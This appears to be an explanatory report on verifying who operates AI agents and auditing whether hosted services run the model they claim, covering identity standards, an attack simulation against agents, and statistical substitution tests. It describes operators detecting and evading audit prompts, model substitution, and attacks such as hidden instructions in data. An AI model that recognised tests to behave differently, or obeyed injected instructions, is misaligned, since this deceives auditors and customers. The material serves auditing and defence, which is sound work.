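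A decentralised identifier is a name whose owner can prove control with a key, without a central registry. It lets the supplier confirm that today's agent holds the same key as last month's, but doesn't show who the owner is. A verifiable credential adds a signed statement from somebody else, such as a trade body's confirmation that Tallow is a member, and is only as reliable as that body's checks. Both are finished standards of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which made the identifiers a Recommendation in July 2022. Neither was designed specifically for AI agents.

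Workload certificates identify a running program inside a company's systems. In SPIFFE, the most established scheme, a server checks facts about the program, such as the machine and account it runs on, then issues a short-lived certificate. This is useful to Tallow, which may run thousands of programs and needs to know which one is requesting customer data. It is less useful to the hinge supplier, because Tallow controls the server that does the checking. Otsuka and colleagues write that these certificates authenticate the container and not its contents.

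Payment companies have their own schemes. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, a shopping agent signs its requests with a key that the merchant can look up, which proves that Visa has accepted the agent into its programme. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, records the customer's authorisation. The customer signs a "mandate" describing the purchase, which the merchant can produce if the customer later denies having agreed. Neither protocol would help a supplier judge an enquiry that hasn't yet led to a payment. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user's identity, but in August NIST described that work as still in its early phases.

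Standards written for agents are at an early stage too. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. An individual draft carries no endorsement and expires after six months unless renewed. The documents by Sharif, by Reece, and by Kasselman and colleagues are all individual drafts. The last has authors from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, and its July 2026 version explains how to combine SPIFFE, OAuth and similar standards without inventing a new protocol. A document defining a common format for naming workloads is further along because a working group has adopted it, but it was still a draft in March 2026, according to the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*.

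NIST is further behind. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public in February whether and how to demonstrate existing standards on agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST published follow-up blog posts in August and October, the second titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and describes the project as a potential one on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's term for AI). Booth and colleagues also left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase, which excludes cases such as an unknown company's purchasing agent emailing a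 hinge supplier.

### The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, November 2026) combines many of these parts and tests them against attacks. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority and swaps public keys with its partners, so no authority sits above them all. An authority may vouch only for its own organisation. An intruder who took over the hinge supplier's authority could therefore invent new agents for the supplier but not for Tallow.

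Nguyen and Husain's design has five layers, which they call planes. The identity plane checks that the agent signed the request with its own key, and the trust plane checks its certificate. The attestation plane compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions. The policy plane applies fixed rules whenever an agent uses a tool, such as a ban on changing another organisation's records. The accountability plane writes each permitted action into a signed log. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so later edits can be detected.

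Nguyen and Husain built a simulation of eight organisations, each with five agents doing university office work, and used two of the organisations for the security tests. They tried 14 attacks on agents running on five models, with five wordings of each attack and three repetitions. A panel of five judge models decided by majority whether the defences had stopped each attempt. With no defences, the agents resisted 43% of the attacks on average, because the models refused some requests. With the first four planes switched on, this rose to 84%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% against 91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

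| Attack | Stopped with no defences | Stopped with four planes |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Substituted model | 0% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Order to change another organisation's records | 15% | 71% |
| Hidden instructions in data | 51% | 52% |

The overall figure depends on which attacks are included. For three of the 14, Nguyen and Husain measured only some of the stages and inferred the rest. Without those three, the rise is from 40% to 80%. Four of the five judges were also among the models under attack, and results for attacks that no plane addressed moved by 10 to 25 points for no apparent reason. The scores of 100% are more reliable but less surprising, since they come from programs doing what they were written to do, such as rejecting expired certificates. The most useful result may be the zero for model substitution. The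 substitute did its job, so nothing in the agents' behaviour revealed the swap.

The attestation plane caught every swap, but the simulation's conditions were favourable. Nguyen and Husain describe the plane's checks as "simple comparisons and hashes done in the same process, not signed reports". The simulation had no separate, possibly dishonest party producing the measurements, so they saw no reason to sign them. They also released a separate software package in which the calling agent sends a signed report of its model, tools and prompt. The agent's host produces that report, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the receiver can't detect a false one from a compromised host.

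In the purchasing example, Tallow's certificate authority would write the list of approved components, and Tallow's computers would report what was running. If an employee loaded the wrong prompt by accident, or an intruder changed it without taking over the host, the supplier would see a mismatch. But Tallow itself could serve a cheaper model and report the approved one. Nguyen and Husain suggest hardware-backed measurement as a remedy but did not build it.

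The design also assumes that the organisations have found and vetted each other before they swap keys. That is reasonable for universities that exchange student records every year, but less reasonable for a small firm writing to a hinge factory for the first time.

### How much identity to ask for

The best reason to verify who operates an agent is so that someone can be held responsible for any damage it does. Some resellers of access to AI models are anonymous, and a customer who caught one serving the wrong model would have nobody to sue. Verifying an operator's legal identity also makes it harder for them to escape a bad reputation by taking a new name.

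Knowing who operates an agent may help less in court than it seems. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, so a supplier might know who Tallow is and still have to argue over whether Tallow or the gate makers should pay. Tallow could also be a registered shell company with $100 in the bank, which would pass every identity check but could pay no more than $100 of a judgment. For a large order, a supplier might reasonably want a deposit as well as proof of identity.

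Verifying identity reduces privacy, even for honest customers. If the supplier learns which firm is buying before it quotes a price, it can look up the firm and guess how much the firm will pay, a risk familiar from the headphone experiment. Nguyen and Husain concede that their certificates and logs may reveal which organisations deal with each other. A verifiable credential can reduce the problem by proving only that the buyer is a registered company, while the issuer keeps the name and releases it if a court asks. The supplier then has to trust the issuer to have the right name and to hand it over.

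Small operators may suffer more from vetting, which takes time and money and can end with a payment network or certificate authority turning them away. If big suppliers accept only agents from a short list of companies, a two-person operator with an excellent agent may never get to prove its quality. The history of website certificates is partly encouraging, because they became nearly universal once authorities gave them away. But the free certificates prove only control of a domain, which a computer can check in seconds. Checking a company's documents still costs money, and a small operator has fewer customers to spread that cost over.

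Identity schemes also differ on what counts as one agent. In one day, Tallow might run 4,000 copies of its purchasing agent, each for ten minutes, and replace the model partway through. Sharif would give every running copy its own identity. In Nguyen and Husain's scheme, the identifier is a hash of the agent's public key, so copies that share a key count as one agent, as do the versions before and after the model change if the key stays the same. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities tied to a signature of the current code and model, so the version with the new model would count as a new agent.

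The right unit to identify depends on the identifier's purpose. To cancel one runaway order without disrupting Tallow's other customers, the gate makers need an identifier for that copy or that task. To judge how well the agent bargains, they need one for the version. A supplier that wants to be paid can mostly ignore both and ask for Tallow's legal name and proof that the gate makers approved the order. Even that would be excessive for a price enquiry, but it is sensible before shipping $10,000 worth of hinges.

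## Why claims about execution are hard to audit

Suppose the gate makers have confirmed that Tallow Ltd really operates their purchasing agent. They now hire an auditor to find out whether it runs Gemma-4-31B with the published prompt. The auditor opens an account, puts the agent through some test negotiations and asks Tallow for its server logs. Everything agrees with Tallow's claim. Unfortunately, a dishonest operator could have produced the same evidence, for five reasons:

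1. The auditor sees only what goes into the agent, what comes out, and what the operator hands over.
2. Many different programs give the same outputs on any finite set of tests.
3. The operator chooses which program answers each request, and may recognise a test.
4. An honest service also varies.
5. The logs and configuration files come from the party under audit.

If all five hold, such an audit can't prove an execution claim made by an operator willing to deceive. It may still catch an operator that is careless or mistaken.

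Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write the auditor's task as a statistical test. Let $P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the advertised model gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x)$ the probability that the service gives it. The auditor starts from the assumption that the operator is honest,

$$H_0:\; P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x,$$

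and looks for evidence against it. A clear difference on one prompt is enough to reject $H_0$, but agreement on a thousand prompts doesn't prove it, because the service may differ on the next one. So the auditor can refute the operator's claim more easily than confirm it. Even a proof of $H_0$ would fall short of an execution claim, since two different programs can give every answer with the same probability.

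### How well the premises hold up

The auditor could ask to inspect the machines, as casino regulators do. A casino inspector can open a slot machine and compare a hash of its software with the approved version. This works because the inspector opens the same machine that the gambler plays. But Tallow might rent 300 servers, and an inspector who finds Gemma-4-31B on ten of them can't tell which of the 300 wrote Tuesday's email to the hinge supplier. A surprise visit would be better, especially if the inspector could follow a live request from the firm's account to the machine that answers it, though that would be strong evidence only about that one request.

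Tallow could also put its code in escrow by depositing a copy with a neutral third party. The auditor could then read and test the program, but Tallow might never run the deposited version. Visits and escrow make cheating harder, but they rule it out only on machines that an inspector is watching at the time.

The more requests an auditor tests, the less likely a different program is to match on all of them. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 requests at random from the kind that the firm sends, and the service's answers all match those of a trusted copy of Gemma. If the answers are repeatable enough to compare one by one, the auditor can be 95% confident that the service departs from Gemma on fewer than one such request in 1,000. This is probably good enough for ordinary hinge orders, but it is poor protection against a rare, deliberate exception. If Tallow has altered the agent to accept high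 prices from one favoured supplier, who appears in one request in 50,000, the 3,000 tests have only a 6% chance of including that supplier.

These figures also assume that Tallow treats tests like ordinary work. Cai and colleagues describe how an operator could compare each incoming prompt with known test questions, by hash, matching text or similarity of meaning, and send suspected tests to the real model. If somebody keeps repeating a prompt, the operator can temporarily serve the real model more often.

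An auditor can test covertly by sending realistic orders through an ordinary customer's account. Suppose Tallow sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model, and that model's answers reveal the substitution a fifth of the time. A hundred tests that Tallow can't recognise have an 87% chance of catching it at least once. If Tallow recognises 95% of the tests and answers those with the model it claims to run, the chance falls to about 10%.

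The gate makers can choose the tests afterwards. They save all their negotiations, and a month later the auditor reruns a random sample on a trusted copy of Gemma. Tallow can't recognise a test that nobody has chosen yet, so it would have to serve the firm honestly nearly all the time or risk discovery. This is probably the strongest objection to the five-premise argument. Tallow might still guess which customers are likely to check, and cheat the others. The auditor also needs a full record of what the model received, including the results of catalogue searches, and some of that record would have to come from Tallow.

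If a test does find a difference, Tallow can blame honest variation. A model's output is partly random, engineers fix bugs, and an operator may reroute requests when its servers are busy. Cai and colleagues count such rerouting as substitution, even though the motive can be benign. Tallow could give up most of these excuses by publishing its settings, holding them fixed for a year and announcing every change. An unexplained difference would then breach its promise, whatever the cause. Some variation would remain, since a model's rounding errors can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. Holding the settings fixed would also make customers wait longer for improvements.

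The remaining evidence is in the records. A log entry stating that Gemma answered at 10:42 is about as reliable as Tallow's word, because Tallow wrote it. Sending a hash of the log to an outsider every night would stop Tallow from rewriting old entries, but not from writing false ones. Records that somebody else creates are better evidence. If Tallow claims to run a 31-billion-parameter model on every request but its cloud bill covers only a tenth of the computing this would take, it would need to explain the difference. Remote attestation extends this idea by having the machine's hardware sign a record of what it loaded.

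An employee with documents may also quickly expose a dishonest company, but an auditor can't make a whistleblower come forward. If only three engineers control where requests go, the absence of a whistleblower is weak evidence of honesty.

### Volkswagen's test software

Volkswagen fooled auditors who had its product in their own laboratory. US regulators tested diesel cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, and followed a published schedule of speeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers realised that they couldn't design an engine that both met the standards and sold well, so they wrote software that recognised the schedule. The emissions controls worked fully during a test, but the software cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted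 amount of nitrogen oxides. The software detected a test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the official notice of violation quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

In 2014 engineers used the steering wheel to make the software better at detecting tests, then installed the change in cars that customers already owned. The company told regulators that this update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

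Volkswagen's cars looked clean to anyone who watched an official emissions test. In March 2014 West Virginia University published road measurements that were far worse than the laboratory results but didn't show why. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical faults. The company didn't admit until September 2015, after regulators had demanded an explanation, that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

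Volkswagen had chosen which program ran, recognised the tests, blamed ordinary variation and supplied misleading records. Road tests still exposed the gap. A week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would screen cars for software that recognises tests, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The settlement also required the company to test in-use cars with portable equipment.

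A hosted agent is harder to audit than Volkswagen's cars were. First, the law limits nitrogen oxide emissions, but nobody has set the correct price for a hinge, so a poor result is harder to notice. Second, Volkswagen had already sold about 590,000 cars containing the software, so its customers had the evidence, whereas Tallow could delete a substitute model in minutes.

### Nate's hidden workers

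Customers of the shopping app Nate could hardly tell from a delivered order whether software or a contractor in the Philippines had filled in the order form. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025), the US securities regulator's civil case against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, describes a prospective investor's attempt to check. One of the investor's employees made a purchase through the app, which appeared to succeed, and also asked how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. The SEC alleges that workers were completing virtually every order by hand.

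It also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers would complete those people's orders promptly. An investor might have learned more by ordering from an email address that wasn't on the list and timing the order, especially since Saniger had told another investor that orders took 10 seconds on average.

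According to the SEC, better evidence existed inside the company, where an employee confirmed the true automation rate to Saniger in a June 2021 message. The US Department of Justice alleges that Saniger falsely called such figures a trade secret to justify hiding them. The technology news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's claims in June 2022. Nate then failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023, after raising more than $42 million. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the criminal case was still awaiting pretrial motions in mid-2026, according to *The First Real Test*, a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

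### Grok's published prompts

Publishing a prompt seems a simple way to avoid such suspicion. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", and the company blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without proper review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

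In July 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X began to praise Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to "an upstream code path" had added outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran experiments to find the lines responsible. One of those lines told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison reports that he looked for that line in the prompts xAI had published and found that it had never been there.

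Outsiders could read the published file and Grok's replies. The replies showed that something was wrong, but the public had to rely on xAI to learn which instructions were to blame. Nothing here proves that xAI meant to mislead anyone. Its staff updated the public copy by hand, and the outdated instructions came from other code. Willison suggested updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, which would keep staff from forgetting to do it but wouldn't stop an operator from deceiving readers. To check that the file matches what the service runs, readers would need evidence that the operator couldn't simply write itself, such as a hardware-signed measurement covering all the code that adds instructions.

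Asking a model for its prompt is not a reliable check. One user got Grok 4 Heavy to print what looked like its prompt, but Willison pointed out that the model might have found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4 online, and that outsiders couldn't be sure.

### A substitute that nobody can distinguish

Nate's shoppers got what they ordered. Suppose Tallow trains a cheaper model to imitate Gemma-4-31B so well that no test of its answers can distinguish the two, then secretly serves the copy and charges for Gemma. Have the gate makers lost anything? Small changes to a model can already be nearly this hard to detect. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish models' writing from that of their 8-bit copies, the classifiers did no better than chance.

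Tallow could argue that its customers have lost nothing, since they wanted hinges at a good price and the copy gets the same price Gemma would have. Few people ask which brand of calculator their accountant uses. The gate makers might answer that they would have demanded a discount if they had known, but that is a complaint about what Tallow charges, and the work is just as good. Tallow seems to be right about the output.

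Two services can give identical answers while sending the customer's text to different places, so comparing answers doesn't show whether the text stays confidential. If the copy runs on another company's computers, the firm's $5.00 limit may be in that company's logs. Nate's software was supposed to enter each shopper's billing and delivery details, so if contractors completed the purchases by hand, they presumably handled those details too. Tallow could fairly respond that Gemma would leak just as much on the same computers. The gate makers therefore need to know which model the program is, where it runs, and who can read its data.

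Untested situations are harder to judge, because "no test can distinguish them" may mean only that no test has done so yet. The copy could then behave differently when a supplier goes bankrupt halfway through an order or hides an instruction in a quotation. Anyone can download Gemma and look for such weaknesses, but the findings apply to Gemma's weights, so the gate makers would be relying on other people's tests of a model they aren't using.

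The phrase may instead mean that the two models would agree on every possible request. This loss would then disappear. The thought experiment can assume such agreement, but no finite set of answers could prove it, so Tallow could not know whether it was true.

The gate makers also care what the agent will do next year. Gemma's weights are a fixed file, so they could keep it and run it elsewhere if Tallow closed, whereas Tallow can retrain its own copy whenever it likes. Tallow has also lied about its model once, when the lie seemed harmless, and the next substitute may be worse. A firm deciding whether to give Tallow all its purchasing might change its mind if it knew about the lie, much as Nate's investors would have wanted to know that every sale needed a worker. For a single order of hinges, a defender of Tallow could reasonably say that the lie is only evidence about its character and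 that the substitution itself did no damage.

### Trade secrets and the auditor's access

Tallow could settle some of these doubts by making its systems public, but honest operators also have reasons for secrecy. Suppose Tallow improves the agent by adding a prompt instruction to make a first offer of three-quarters of the customer's limit. If Tallow publishes that instruction, any supplier who receives a first offer of $3.75 can work out that the limit is $5.00.

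*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the same conflict at a public agency that uses a model to help score grant proposals. Applicants who know the scoring rules and the model's habits can tailor their writing to score well instead of proposing better science. But rejected applicants can fairly expect to know that the agency used the model and rules it had declared, and that nobody cut part of their proposal before it reached the model. Bicakci would keep the rules secret from applicants and let an independent auditor check a signed record containing hashes of the proposal, the model and the rules. This record would show whether the agency followed its declared procedure, but not whether the procedure was fair.

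Many companies disclose less than Tallow does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of eight leading AI developers, Anthropic and xAI, published the system prompts of their main chatbots. Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and mobile apps but not the service that other companies use to build agents. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI disclose the system prompt to the regulator, but not necessarily to the public, in a report on each model.

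Operators commonly compromise by showing secrets to an auditor in confidence, but the customer then has to trust the auditor, whom the operator may be paying. How much the auditor can establish depends on the kind of access, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes the main kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access includes the weights, so the auditor can study the model's internal calculations or retrain it to look for hidden abilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and the company's own test results.

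Casper and colleagues were mainly concerned with finding dangerous flaws in a model, and the weights are extremely useful for that. The weights are less useful for checking an execution claim, because the firm may be using a different model to answer requests.

Grey-box access can help more, because probabilities reveal small differences that don't show in the text. Cai and colleagues listed what 11 commercial services offered in March 2025. Seven returned at least the probability of each chosen word fragment, and four returned no probabilities. Several large operators had also removed or restricted a control after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full set of probabilities. This makes models harder to copy but also makes it harder to detect a substitution.

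| What the auditor can examine | What this can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | Whether the service differs greatly from the claimed model | Small changes, and requests outside the sample |
| Answers with probabilities | Whether it differs slightly | Requests outside the sample |
| A copy of the weights and code | How that copy behaves | Whether the service runs it |
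| Documents and staff | Whether the operator's account is consistent | Whether the account is true |
| Live servers, under supervision | What those machines run during the visit | Other machines and other days |

Access to live servers comes closest to settling a claim about execution, but an honest operator also has more reason to refuse it than any other kind of access. An inspector who traces the gate makers' request through Tallow's machines may see other customers' negotiations, including the price limits Tallow has promised to keep secret.

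## Testing a hosted model from its outputs

An auditor with no access to Tallow's servers can use the agent's answers to test $H_0$, the null hypothesis that Tallow serves Gemma-4-31B. The auditor flags Tallow if an honest operator would be very unlikely to produce such answers.

Any such test can flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. Its false-alarm rate is the share of honest operators it flags, and its power is the share of dishonest operators it flags. Suppose a test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 70%, and 20 of 200 operators cheat. On average, it will flag 14 of the cheats and 9 of the 180 honest operators, so about two flags in five will be wrong. A single flag is therefore enough reason to investigate an operator further, but weak grounds for suing it.

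### One model, many honest settings

Two honest operators can run Gemma at different temperatures, or with different penalties for repeating words, and their answers will differ. The auditor therefore has to ask whether the answers fit any honest configuration:

$$H_0:\; P_{\text{actual}} = P_c \quad \text{for some } c \in \mathcal{C}.$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of configurations that the auditor accepts as honest, and $P_c$ is the distribution of answers that the advertised model gives under configuration $c$. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis because it covers many distributions instead of one.

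*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared services offering Llama models with the published weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged a service only if it differed from both. Accepting more configurations protects more honest operators but reduces the test's power, because a cheat's answers are more likely to resemble those from one of them. The auditor's choice of configurations also determines what counts as cheating. If $\mathcal{C}$ includes 4-bit copies of Gemma, Tallow can serve a 4-bit copy and pass.

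Comparing a service with a single configuration can produce many false alarms. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, kept the weights of five small open models fixed and changed only the system prompt, so any flag was a false alarm. Gao and colleagues' test raised 10 false alarms in 15 trials, three of them from a system prompt that consisted of a single space. Operators often make changes of this kind. Of 75 services Wang and colleagues checked on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, 44% departed from the model's official message format.

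### Names, style and exam scores

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked several open models, which usually gave at most a family name and a developer. When asked about their size or precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. An operator can also tell a model in the system prompt to give another name. Even without such an instruction, the answer may be wrong. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations.

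Style is harder to fake. An auditor can train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on writing from many models and use it to identify which one wrote the agent's emails. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, such classifiers were right about 98% of the time when distinguishing different models and about 80% of the time when distinguishing larger and smaller models of one series. The classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained themselves failed to detect compression, with accuracies between 48.7% and 51.7% against 8-bit copies.

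Classifiers also do worse when a substitute takes over partway through a conversation, because models imitate the style of earlier messages. One classifier in Tian's experiments recognised 97% of the time that DeepSeek wasn't Claude Sonnet when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% of the time when Sonnet had written the first four replies. When the substitute was Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from Sonnet's developer, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. This matters for a purchasing agent, because negotiating a hinge order can easily take eight emails.

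A benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers, measures something closer to what customers want. It can reveal a much weaker substitute but is poor at detecting a compressed copy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Cai and colleagues measured 78.2% for Llama-3-70B and 77.8% for its 8-bit version. A low score doesn't prove substitution, because an undisclosed high temperature can also lower it. The questions are also public, so a dishonest operator may recognise them.

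### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test needs no exam questions. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Gao and colleagues measure the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $P$ is the distribution of trusted answers, $Q$ the distribution of the service's answers, and $k(y, y')$ a score for how similar two answers are, then

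$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

The auditor takes the average similarity between two trusted answers, adds the average similarity between two of the service's answers, and subtracts twice the average similarity between a trusted answer and one from the service. If the sources are the same, all three averages are equal, so the result is zero.

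Suppose the prompt is "Name a metal for a hinge". The trusted model answers "steel" 80% of the time and "brass" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Let $k$ be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Two trusted answers match with probability 0.68, two service answers match with probability 0.5, and a trusted answer matches a service answer with probability 0.5. The squared MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

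Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same word fragment or character. To test whether the gap between the two sets of answers is larger than chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle answers between the sets many times and recalculate the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

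With 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, this test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed or altered to leave a hidden statistical mark in their text. It produced the earlier finding that 11 of 31 Llama services differed from the published weights. Some of the differences were as large as those between different models. Percy Liang, one of the three authors, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses his role and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

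The test is much weaker against an operator that substitutes only some of the answers. If a fraction $\rho$ comes from the substitute, the squared MMD is $\rho^2$ times what it would be if all the answers did. In the hinge example, substituting a tenth of the answers reduces it from 0.18 to 0.0018, which is too small to distinguish from chance with a few hundred answers. Cai and colleagues found the same weakness when they mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its 8-bit copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

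For agents, the auditor can compare actions instead of text. Wang and colleagues offered models several tools that did the same job, such as three calendars, and recorded which one each model chose. Models choose consistently enough that the test told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open models, and changing the system prompt caused only one false alarm in 15 trials. But this test also becomes less reliable when an operator mixes models. It failed to detect GPT-4o-mini replacing GPT-4o on half the requests. The gate makers also can't add tools to Tallow's finished agent, so the test would be more useful to Tallow itself, if Tallow bought its model from another company.

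### Token probabilities

A model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a set of probabilities, which hold far more information than the token itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the auditor sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the auditor averages several readings and compares the averages over time. This method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

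Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 services hourly for more than four months and found, for example, 11 likely changes among 71 services run by the company Chutes. Their method can't distinguish a software update from a switch to a cheaper model. It also compares a service only with its own past, so it can't detect a substitute that the operator has used since the service's first day. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter returned the probabilities the method needs.

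If the advertised model has open weights, the auditor can run a copy and calculate probabilities without the operator's help. Zhu and colleagues take one answer from the service and rank it by likelihood among about 100 answers that the local copy gives to the same prompt. If the operator is honest, every rank is equally likely. Like the MMD test, this method checks a pattern over many answers. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts both methods with re-running a request using the same random seed, which can check one particular answer.

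### An audit of unofficial resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied several of these tests to what they call shadow APIs, resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 without documenting where their access comes from. These resellers often serve countries where the developer doesn't sell its models. The researchers found 17 of them in use in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, 24 services in total.

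The main test was fingerprinting, in which the auditor sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 services matched a model other than the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model, but less closely than they should have.

Zhang and colleagues say a service diverges if it behaves differently from the official one, which could have many causes. They call this evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model. Even then they make no claim about intent, since the reseller may have misconfigured its software or bought from a supplier that deceived it.

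The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show why the first distinction matters. On questions from a medical licensing exam, the official service scored 83.82%, while all three resellers scored about 37%. Yet the model passed its fingerprint test at all three. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning turned down to save money. If so, the resellers didn't substitute another model, but a medical researcher using their services would still have got badly wrong results.

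Other failures are harder to interpret. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics contest. A model that small should score far lower, so the fingerprint may have identified the wrong model. In four of the 11 failures, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which doesn't look like simple cost-cutting.

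There are too many failures for false alarms to explain, though. In a trial with known models, the fingerprint wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time, which would produce about one false alarm among 24 services. The MMD test flagged honest services 4.7% of the time and missed 18.7% of substitutions. Price did not predict how far a reseller's accuracy fell below the official service's, although 24 services are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

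### API-TAIL, step by step

*API-TAIL*, which TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, addresses both partial substitution and undocumented honest settings, two of the hardest problems. To distinguish them, it relies on the fact that a higher temperature makes all of an operator's answers somewhat more surprising, whereas an occasional substitute produces a few answers that stand out from the rest.

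The auditor first collects 200 answers, one per prompt, and runs each through a trusted copy of the advertised model. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a token with a probability of one half scores 0.7 and one with a probability of 1% scores 4.6. Some passages are naturally less predictable than others. The auditor therefore compares each token's surprisal $s_t$ with the value $H_t$ that the model would expect at that point, and divides the total difference by its standard deviation:

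$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the surprisal at token $t$. If an answer's expected total surprisal under the model is 150, with a standard deviation of 12, and its actual total is 186, its $z$ is 3.

Next the auditor fits one temperature to the whole batch, because all of these quantities depend on it. The auditor tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the $z$ scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that an honest operator's settings cause. It helps a substitute much less, because no single temperature makes its answers look typical of Gemma.

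The auditor then counts the answers whose $z$ is still above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers from the trusted copy under 16 to 19 honest configurations, which vary in temperature, repetition penalty, precision and system prompt. For each configuration, the auditor simulates many audits and finds the count that 95% of them don't exceed. The largest of these counts becomes the threshold. For Gemma-4-31B, one of the two models tested, the threshold is 5 with ordinary requests, so six outliers among 200 answers are enough to flag the operator.

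TokenRhythm tried this on 26 services that appeared to be honest, 17 running Qwen3.8-27B and 9 running Gemma-4-31B. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%, and most had rates well below 1%. The company judged honesty from the services' documentation and a short test of their settings, so the 26 could have included a service that cheated skilfully.

To measure power, it mixed in real answers from substitutes. Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings with 200 requests and a tenth of the answers substituted. Under the same conditions, TokenRhythm's adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests had no power on short answers. The table gives some of the results for ordinary requests, where answers could be up to about 400 tokens long.

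| Advertised model | Substitute | Power at 5% substitution | At 10% | At 25% |
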